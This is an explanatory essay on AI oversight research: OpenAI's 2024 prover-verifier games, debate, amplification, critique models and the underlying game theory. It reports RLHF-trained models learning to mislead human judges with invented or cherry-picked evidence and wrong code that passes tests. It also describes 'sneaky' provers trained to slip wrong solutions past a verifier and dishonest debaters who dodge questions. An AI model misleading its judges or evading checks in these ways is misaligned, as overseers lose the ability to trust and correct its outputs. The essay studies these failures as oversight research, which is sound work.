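# OpenAI's 2024 prover–verifier games and the return to adversarial oversight

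## Checking a stronger model with a weaker judge

A prover–verifier game trains a language model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues) describes the version that OpenAI published in July 2024. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school maths problems, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. About half the time, the prover instead earns its reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

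Prover–verifier games resemble debate, a method in which two models argue in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Both methods are forms of scalable oversight, which lets a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. More specifically, they are forms of adversarial oversight, in which one model gains by misleading the judge or by exposing another model's errors. Prover–verifier games may derive from debate, or two groups of researchers may have independently developed similar methods because they faced the same problem six years apart.

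### The weak judge

Training needs some signal of how well the model did. In Go, the rules supply one. For most useful work nobody can write such a rule, so developers ask human evaluators to rate the model's outputs. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it depends on evaluators who can tell good work from bad.

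Some work is too large or too difficult for a person to judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A person could perhaps judge an economic policy after seeing years of growth figures, but a model would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback. Developers therefore use something they can measure now, such as whether users report being satisfied. A system trained hard enough on reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

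Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. They used two small open models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They paid people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the two question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The judges reported invented or cherry-picked evidence in the answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote.

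The sizes of these effects are specific to small models and hurried judges. On the programming task, the training reward came from passing the two easiest test cases, not from human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because people in a pilot study tended to write simple ones. Still, the judges were trying to be right, since they earned more for correct answers, and training the model made them less accurate.

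### Is checking easier than producing?

Scalable oversight relies on the hope that a judge can recognise good work it could not have done itself, which Kirchner and colleagues call the central hypothesis common to many such methods, including debate. Jan Leike, one of their co-authors, had made the case for it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe that some formal problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and Leike argued that the same is true in ordinary life. He estimated that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well reviewers judge papers, because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees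 would often agree by chance, and they can also agree and both be wrong.

Leike himself listed exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He also warned that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, which matters here because debate and the 2024 game both produce deceptive work during training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for coding agents, producing a complex candidate program is no longer difficult, and reliably checking it has become the harder part. Even where checking is easier than producing, it may still be too hard for a judge who is much less capable than the model.

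What the judge sees also affects how hard an answer is to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's announcement of the game, includes this problem: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? A judge who sees only "45" has to solve the problem to check it. A judge who also sees the steps (Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 and her father is 5 × 9 = 45) can compare each one with the wording of the problem.

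### Debate, amplification and the game

In debate, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge who has read the whole exchange picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, false answers tend to lose and the models learn to stop giving them, even when the judge could not have answered the question alone. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. It also acknowledged that people might be too biased, or not capable enough, to judge even the simplest fact in dispute.

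In an imagined debate about the age of Shawna's father, Alice answers 45 and Bob answers 75. Bob explains that Shawna is 15 and that five times 15 is 75. His arithmetic is correct, but Alice replies that he got 15 by multiplying Aliya's age by five, when he should have multiplied it by three. The judge now needs to reread only one sentence of the problem. The rules allow both models to give the same answer, so Bob could also have answered 45, and the hope is that after enough training he would.

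Iterated amplification, which Christiano and Amodei also helped develop at OpenAI, has no opponent. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to give that answer directly, so the next round starts with better copies. In the problem about Shawna's father, one copy would work out Shawna's age and the person would multiply it by five. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program splitting the questions instead of a person. Amplification is closely related to debate, which Irving and colleagues report they found while trying to understand amplification better.

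The 2024 game, which OpenAI calls checkability training, starts from problems whose answers the developers already know. The developers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover against the verifier in two roles, set by its prompt. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, and the cycle repeats.

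In the problem about the age of Shawna's father, the helpful prover learns to work out the ages one at a time and arrives at 45. OpenAI also published two attempts by the sneaky prover. After one round of training, it correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but calculates 5 × 9 as 36. After three rounds, it makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication is now correct, but the solution misreads the problem, so a checker that looks only at the arithmetic would miss the error.

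### Legibility, completeness, soundness and labels

Legibility is how easily a person can tell whether a solution is correct. A legible solution need not reveal how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit, and they acknowledge that this is one measure among many. Checkability is how easily a verifier model can tell whether a solution is correct. The two can differ, and one purpose of the 2024 experiments was to find out whether training for checkability also improves legibility.

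Checkability has two parts. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of a given class can write. In the 2024 work, that class is provers of the same kind as the helpful one. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. For Shawna's father, completeness requires the verifier to accept the worked solution that ends in 45. Soundness requires it to reject the 36, the 75 and any other wrong solution that these provers could write, including those they haven't written yet. Tests can therefore show that a verifier is unsound, or that it has not failed so far. Real models fully achieve neither property, and Kirchner and colleagues look for approximate versions of both.

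A ground-truth label is an answer known in advance to be correct, here 45. Checkability training uses labels to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong and to decide whether the prover has done what its role requires. The label covers only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out would count as correct. A more serious limitation is that the training depends on labels, and the weak-judge problem is worst where nobody has them. Amplification does not assume such labels, and neither does debate as its inventors intended it to be used.

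Later experiments bring in three more terms:

- The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it trains for checkable solutions rather than for correct answers alone.
- A consultancy is a set-up in which the judge hears a single adviser, who may be arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.
- A critique model is a model that developers train to point out flaws in another model's output for a human evaluator.

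### Where the adversary stands

In debate, the judge hears from an opponent before every verdict, so Alice can point out the wrong multiplier while it can still change the outcome. In the 2024 game, the verifier reads and scores a single solution with nobody to point out the line where 3 × 5 should have been 3 × 3. The game uses an adversary only during training, when the sneaky prover supplies wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from.

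Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the models can answer without a debate, so users of a debate-trained model might never see an opponent's objections either. But in a debate the judge hears those objections before reaching a verdict, whereas the verifier in a prover–verifier game scores each solution by itself. This difference matters again when somebody doubts an answer. With a debate-trained model, that person could run a new debate and hear the best objection another model can find. Someone who doubts the helpful prover's work has the solution, perhaps a verifier's score, and whatever they can spot alone.

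Debate and prover–verifier games also fail in different ways. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained that a debater's victory is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. How much a verifier's high score means depends on whether training prepared the verifier for the kinds of mistake the solution might contain. Human readers are in a weaker position because they never went through that training, so any benefit to them has to come from how the helpful prover has learned to write.

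Labels help explain why the adversary has a different job in each method. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that debate has no player assigned to fool the human. They did not want to train models explicitly for deception, and they did not know in advance what "fooling" would mean on a question whose answer nobody knows. In the 2024 game, the developers know the answers, so they can reward a solution for being wrong.

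### Three questions

Whether the 2024 game brought debate back depends on three separate matters, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Publication dates, researchers' statements and changes of employer bear on whether OpenAI had dropped debate. Barnes told Filan in the same interview that she was no longer working on it. By 2023 Geoffrey Irving was at Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed new rules for debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Research has continued since then, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Work on debate therefore continued in the field even if it lapsed at OpenAI. The evidence about OpenAI is limited, because a gap in its published papers could hide unpublished work.

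Whether the 2024 game is adversarial oversight in debate's sense depends on its rules, what mathematicians can prove from them, and how verifiers and people perform in experiments, not on what anyone at OpenAI intended. Kirchner and colleagues liken their set-up to a single-turn debate in which the two provers argue for different answers, but add that it is closer to consultancy because the judge never sees both sides together.

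The prover–verifier game would be a revival of debate if Kirchner and colleagues knowingly took up the earlier line of research, with its problem and the difficulty it left unsolved. It would be a convergent reinvention if they reached a similar method from another starting point, without building on that research. Similar rules cannot settle which it is, and the strongest evidence is authorship, acknowledgements and stated sources of inspiration. Kirchner and colleagues name as their inspiration a prover–verifier game that Anil and colleagues published in 2021. They also cite the 2018 debate paper, which proves that they knew of it but is weaker evidence that they built on it.

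## What happened to debate at OpenAI, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI published experiments on debate from May 2018 to December 2020. By February 2021 all three inventors of the method had left the company, and Beth Barnes, who worked on the later trials, had moved to other projects. The remaining alignment researchers took up a related idea, training models to point out flaws for a human evaluator. Two people who worked on this, Jan Leike and Nat McAleese, later co-wrote the 2024 prover–verifier paper. OpenAI therefore stopped developing debate in its original form but kept working on the problem that debate addresses.

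### Two players and a few pixels

The language models of 2018 could not hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues began with pictures. Two players see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, but the judge does not. One player claims the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has seen four or six in total. Neither can misreport a pixel, though the liar can choose misleading ones. The judge, a small image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, picks whichever of the two claimed digits looks more likely.

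The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. Debate raised these figures to 88.9% and 85.2%, even though an image counted as a success only if the honest player could beat all nine possible lies. Much of the gain came from requiring the liar to name a digit before play began and stick to it. When the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels best supported, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

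In this experiment, a search program, not a trained model, chose each player's moves after trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The result therefore describes near-perfect play and does not show whether training would produce it. Even with such play, a liar could often pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8, probably because the players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would need ink.

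Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge fixed. They warned that training the judge together with the players would be a particularly bad test of debate, because such training assumes that somebody knows the truth during the game. The 2024 game trains its judge this way, using labelled solutions to teach the verifier between rounds.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk to the judge and draw rectangles, and each could reveal one pixel. In an example from the paper, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players were skilled,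 but they played only informally and reported no figures. They acknowledged that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work on hard moral questions.

### People in place of models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell argued that researchers could study the human side of debate before language models were ready for it, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time.

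OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team ran trials of this kind in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to hiring a physicist. Paying physicists according to how good their answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. If you could find rules under which a layperson reliably gets good answers from a physicist, you might be able to train a very capable model under the same rules. If no such rules work for people, that is a reason to worry about the models.

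At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen no argument or only one side's explanation. The workers tended to rush, but debate still didn't work reliably when the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each transcript.

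The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a stricter standard. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In theory, debate gives honesty a systematic advantage, and Barnes and colleagues wanted to see that advantage rather than a small improvement over a baseline. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the correct answer while the other defended a worse one.

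### How the rules changed

Dishonest debaters mostly avoided being caught by dodging questions. In one debate, the honest player asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest player pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to take back control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team replaced free text with rounds. In each round, both debaters make a short case of a few claims and object to parts of the other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round deals with just one of the challenged objections. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, and by then the judge should have only a very small question to decide.

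Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest answer is 8, but the dishonest debater says 9. In the next round, the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and then that two of them lie between 5 and 10. The judge now only has to check a handful of numbers. The only prime strictly between 5 and 10 is 7, so the claim is false unless "between" includes 5, in which case the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice.

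Debates depended on this sort of ambiguity more often as the rounds became narrower. In the physics debates, phrases like "the iceberg" were ambiguous. One dishonest argument was that air escapes from an iceberg, so the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that step true. The honest debater could rarely explain this in 250 characters to a judge who didn't know the physics.

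The team's answer was cross-examination, which saves a copy of each debater when they make a statement so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent is attacking, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. In the primes example, it has to commit to whether "between" includes 5. If it gives different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied as models easily can, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

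In their second report, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano list further failures and the changes they made in response:

| What went wrong | How the rules changed |
|---|---|
| Debaters avoided questions and steered away from their weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| A debater changed the meaning of a word between rounds | Opponents can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
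| Each claim was true but together they misled | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| "True" and "false" did not fit every claim | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing what to discuss next costs points |
| Confident claims beat honest estimates of probability | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of wins |
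| A long argument hid a flaw that neither debater could locate | None |

Making debaters give up points to choose the topic works because they know which of them has really made a mistake and the judge doesn't. As Barnes explained to Filan, a judge who hears two experts accuse each other of an error can't tell which accusation to examine, so the rules leave that choice to the debaters. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can give up points several times, because the debate will end at the mistake and the points won there will make up for those lost. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep giving up points but will never reach a mistake.

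If the winner of a debate is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, a model trained to win would learn to overstate its confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities earn the most on average.

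The last row of the table is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano could not solve. It weakened the case for debate, but the evidence for it came from arguments the researchers had written themselves. Barnes told Filan that they had "eyeballed" a number of these arguments and that the finding was "really not very solid". She wanted somebody to test it properly. She also thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the trials in general. The two reports show in detail how debates between people go wrong, but they don't measure how often the honest debater won under the final rules, so they are much better evidence of debate's problems than of whether it works overall.

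### Who left, and when

Geoffrey Irving seems to have left first. He was one of the four main researchers on the 2019 trials, along with Barnes, Christiano and Long Ouyang. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano credited him only with feedback. He had moved to DeepMind, where he later continued his work on debate with Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

Barnes and Christiano published their second report on 23 December 2020. On 29 December OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving, and at the end of January 2021 Paul Christiano announced that he had left too. In April 2021, when Filan published the interview, Barnes was still at OpenAI but described herself as a sort of "miscellaneous safety strategy person". In 2022 she joined the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, to lead its work on evaluating models.

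Amodei's departure is weak evidence that debate ended because its people left. He co-wrote the 2018 paper but was not among the main researchers on the human trials. OpenAI announced that he and several colleagues wanted to start a project with less product development and more research, and did not mention debate. That project became Anthropic. The Reflection team, which was responsible for debate at OpenAI, had seven members when Amodei left. In August 2022 four of them were still at the company and none had gone to Anthropic. OpenAI had by then renamed the team the Alignment team.

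Christiano's departure matters more because he had worked on both rounds of trials. In the same month, Leike arrived from DeepMind to lead alignment research and brought his own approach to scalable oversight. The researchers had already given other reasons for the change of method, and nobody involved attributed it to the change of leader, though that is a plausible explanation.

### What the researchers gave as reasons

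Some of the reasons were published before Christiano left. In December 2020, he and Barnes wrote that they were now considering how to trust what a model has learned from data when it can't justify that knowledge step by step in a debate. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably help more with this than more experiments with people. Barnes gave Filan the same account four months later. The team had found several faults that new rules could fix and one that rules apparently could not fix, and had decided to move on.

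Another reason, Barnes said, was that she and, she thought, Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train models by debate. They expected to use something closer to iterated amplification, and studied debate because it was simpler to try out with people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, while imitating amplification properly, with a question split into 30 parts, takes 30 people who haven't seen the whole problem. The two methods share most of their weaknesses, so a dishonest strategy that wins a debate also reveals a problem for amplification. Barnes thought Irving took debate more seriously as a method to use.

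If that is right, at least two of the people running OpenAI's trials had never been committed to debate as a product of their research. For them, stopping the trials was more like putting away a testing tool than abandoning a method. But Barnes was speaking after the work had ended, and she was describing other people's views as well as her own.

In a July 2023 discussion, Christiano said he did not think the obfuscated arguments problem had been a major factor in what most people chose to work on. He considered it an obstacle to using debate or amplification on ever more capable systems, but saw little sign that it was yet a practical problem for moderately superhuman ones. He mainly regretted that work on such methods with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been premature. In the same discussion, Leike gave a similar explanation for why outsiders had heard so little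 about debate. His best guess was that researchers had lost interest in toy tasks and in experiments with people alone, and that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

These accounts fit the early papers. Irving and colleagues had used pixels and human debaters because models could not yet argue in words, and these substitutes limited the trials. Leike was in charge by the time models could write usable objections, but he had joined after the trials ended, so he was not explaining his own decision.

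### From debaters to critics

Leike had developed his approach with several colleagues at DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets it out as a research agenda, with no experimental result comparable to the MNIST figures. The approach, recursive reward modelling, starts from ordinary training on human ratings and gives the human evaluator a model as an assistant. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum (collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*), Leike explains that one model tries to do what the user wants and a second helps the person evaluate it. If the first model proposes a plan, for example, the second might point out its largest weakness. The method is recursive because developers can train the assistant in the same way, with help from another assistant.

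The second model sounds a lot like an opponent in a debate, and its critique is roughly what Alice offers when she points out that Bob used the wrong multiplier. But Bob doesn't get to reply, and nobody declares a winner. The approach also resembles amplification closely enough to cause confusion. When asked how the two were related, Leike said he was "not entirely sure" and added that other people seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda as well.

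OpenAI first tried recursion in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Leike and Christiano, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. Human evaluators could check each step without reading the book. The finished summaries were usually mediocre. People who had read the books gave them six out of seven, about the average for a human-written summary, only 5% of the time, and five out of seven 15% of the time. The method had no adversary, so it owes more to amplification than to debate.

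The next step was to train models to write critiques. William Saunders, who had built the web interface for the debate trials, led *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), with co-authors including Ouyang and Leike. They trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, each of which answered a question about a passage. Models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some that were deliberately misleading. Human evaluators found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques.

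Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and, on most tasks, were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could recognise some bad answers without stating what was wrong with them. This is a serious limitation for both debate and critiques, which rely on the critic to explain the flaw to the judge.

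In June 2024, three weeks before the prover–verifier paper, McAleese and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then describe each bug as if they had caught it themselves. OpenAI then trained the critic, using human ratings of its critiques as the reward. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of that data was not code. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

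CriticGPT is a form of adversarial oversight, since one model is rewarded for exposing another model's errors. Saunders's critics are a less clear case, because they learned by imitation and earned no reward for finding flaws. Neither project trained a model to mislead; people wrote the misleading summaries and inserted the bugs. In the prover–verifier game, a model produced the errors instead, so OpenAI no longer had to pay for each one, and the errors could become harder to spot as the verifier improved.

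The critique models therefore connect debate to the 2024 game through shared people and subject matter. Saunders and Ouyang had worked on the debate trials, and Leike and McAleese wrote about both critics and provers. These links don't prove that the game grew out of debate, but they make it hard to argue that OpenAI had lost touch with the earlier research.

### Leike's reply in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that aimed to solve, within four years, the technical problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and put Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but was deeply sceptical of the plan, which he thought would not make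 the hard parts of the problem easier.

The announcement was discussed on the forum LessWrong, under *Linkpost Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked whether OpenAI's work on critiques continued its work on debate and recursive reward modelling, and whether this would be its main approach. He also had the impression that interest in debate and amplification outside OpenAI had fallen a lot over the previous three years, and wondered whether the obfuscated arguments problem was the cause.

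Leike replied that OpenAI was indeed planning to "continue to pursue these directions for scalable oversight". He expected such methods, along with several other techniques, to contribute much to aligning models that were roughly as good as people at alignment research. He did not really understand why many people had "updated so heavily" on the obfuscated arguments problem. He had never seen a good reason to think that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect the problem to get in the way for a while on the tasks that interested him most.

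Leike's reply to Dai is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that OpenAI had rejected debate, because Leike was in charge and said directly that the work would go on. But Dai had asked about three related methods at once, and Leike's phrase "these directions" could mean any of them. Leike named debate when he described experiments at DeepMind and Anthropic, where he understood many people to be optimistic about variants of it. About OpenAI, he said only that the team had tried a little of what lay beyond critique-writing in the early days of GPT-4. That implies OpenAI did at least some work that it did not publish at the time, so the gap in its papers on debate may overstate the gap in its research.

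Later in the same discussion, Leike said he wanted to better understand who wins when a smart model tries to sneak something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human supervisor who has a similarly smart model to help. A year later, the sneaky prover in the 2024 game had much the same goal, but the verifier had no assistant as capable as the prover.

### The Games team and the July paper

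The prover–verifier paper came from a group within Superalignment called the Games team. The name suggests that OpenAI had made room for methods in which models compete, but it doesn't show how large the team was, what else it tried or whether anyone on it saw debate as the team's starting point.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. None of these reasons is a criticism of debate, critiques or prover–verifier games, or shows that OpenAI had turned against any of those methods in particular.

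OpenAI published the paper in July 2024, after three of its six authors, including Leike, had left. Its publication is poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted that summer, because the team behind the experiments no longer existed and a company can release finished work without intending to continue it. The departures don't mean the research had failed, since the only one explained publicly concerned resources and priorities.

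The earlier break is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the winter of 2020 to 2021, OpenAI's debate researchers reported a problem they could not solve, recommended a different kind of research, and lost Christiano, all within about six weeks. Any one of these could have ended the trials. To separate their effects, we would need to know what the team had planned for 2021 before Christiano decided to leave, and what Leike would have done if he had inherited a working debate protocol. Staff lists and publication dates don't show either. Barnes, Christiano and Leike all made their statements afterward, though none of them described debate as a mistake.

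## What the mathematics of the game proves

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if both sides play their game perfectly, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. But the proof assumes a verifier that can check perfectly, so it does not show that a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem about a simpler game.

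### The Toronto game

In the Toronto game, the verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question. The prover sees the same question and sends the verifier a single message before it answers. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose the prover's goal is to convince the verifier that a number has a divisor other than 1 and itself. For 91, the prover can send the message "7", and the verifier only has to divide 91 by 7 to confirm the claim. For 97, which is prime, no message will pass the check. The prover has the same goal in both cases, but pursuing it helps the verifier when the claim is true and means trying to deceive the verifier when the claim is false.

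Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier to be complete and sound. In this game, complete means that some prover can convince it of every correct "yes", and sound means that no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. A verifier that checks the prover's proposed divisor by dividing has both properties, even if it could never find a divisor itself.

### Who commits first

Choosing a strategy in this game means fixing a network's weights, which determine how it responds to any problem. The prover always sends its message before the verifier answers, but either network could fix its weights first, or both could do so at once. The players might also learn which problem they face before, between or after these choices. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders and found that only two reliably lead to a complete and sound verifier.

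In four of the orders, the verifier sees the problem before it fixes its strategy, so it doesn't need to learn how to check anything. Given 91, for example, it can adopt the rule "always say yes", which is right for 91 but useless for other numbers.

If the prover commits to a strategy first and the problem comes last, the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues define the verifier's loss as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, and the prover's loss as minus the logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to yes. Suppose the true answer is yes half the time. If the prover commits to informative messages, the verifier can recognise every no with certainty and give yes a probability of zero on those problems, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover commits to sending the same message every time, the verifier can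 do no better than give yes a probability of 50%, so the prover's loss is 1, using logarithms to base 2. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

When both players choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the problem, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A complete and sound verifier with a matching prover is one such equilibrium, but so is a prover that sends noise to a verifier that ignores it. The verifier would gain nothing by using the noise, and the prover would gain nothing by sending good evidence that the verifier ignores.

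In the two orders that work, the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the problem. The prover then chooses its best reply to that strategy, which the verifier chose knowing how the prover would reply. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader and the prover as follower. Anil and colleagues proved that, in these two orders, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when their strategies are complete and sound. If some message could fool the verifier, or if no message could convince it of a correct answer of yes, the verifier could avoid the resulting loss by switching to a strategy that checks properly.

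This argument works only if the verifier has a better strategy to switch to, so Anil and colleagues assume that at least one of its available strategies is complete and sound. In the divisor example, the verifier must be able to divide but need not be able to search for divisors. The theorem proves that if a weak verifier can check hard problems, best play will lead to one that does, but it does not prove that a weak verifier can check them.

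Which player should commit first also depends on the other rules of the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, proposes a form of debate in which the prover has to commit first.

### Two toy experiments

Anil and colleagues tried the game on two small tasks. In one, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and sends one of 16 symbols to the verifier, which has to work out which number the prover saw. The prover always argues for 1, but it can't send the symbol "1" if it saw a 0, or the symbol "0" if it saw a 1. The verifier should therefore learn to answer 1 only when it receives a "1". They proved that ordinary gradient-based training finds this rule for this task when the two networks choose simultaneously, as long as the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When the prover commits first, training leads it to send only uninformative symbols.

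The other task uses images of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels, each containing one small plus sign. The verifier must determine whether the plus is blue, but it can see only part of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to decide where to look.

A verifier can do well in training for a bad reason, such as an accidental pattern in the prover's messages that gives away the answer. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze each trained verifier and attacked it both by training the prover further and by using an optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. For comparison, they attacked verifiers that had trained with fully cooperative provers.

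Every verifier accepted all the true claims that the answer was yes. The verifiers from cooperative training also accepted all the false ones. In the symbol task, the verifiers from the game rejected every false claim. In the image task, they rejected every false claim when the prover had trained further and 99% when the optimiser wrote the messages. The paper's tables label these figures "precision", the share of yes answers that are true, but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero, the figure given for the cooperatively trained verifiers. The figures do fit "specificity", the share of false claims that a verifier rejects, a term the captions also use.

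In the image task, training produced a sensible checking method that nobody had programmed. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, the location of the patch most likely to convince the verifier. These are still tiny problems with an obvious way to check the answer. The figures for the image task come from the best of four training runs, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may have missed convincing false messages.

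Anil and colleagues drew mainly on the theory of computation, but they also knew OpenAI's work on debate. They cite the 2020 write-up of the trials with human debaters and say their own aim is in the same spirit, since both projects look for ways of arguing that reliably lead to the truth. Debate may therefore have influenced the game that later inspired OpenAI's, but they discuss it in only a few sentences on related work, so it's unclear how much it did.

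### OpenAI's version of the game

Kirchner and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with maths problems that have many possible answers, and their verifier judges a proposed solution instead of classifying the problem. In the Toronto game, the prover becomes an adversary whenever the true answer is no. Every problem in OpenAI's data has a correct answer, so a prover could always be honest, and the adversary comes from the sneaky role instead.

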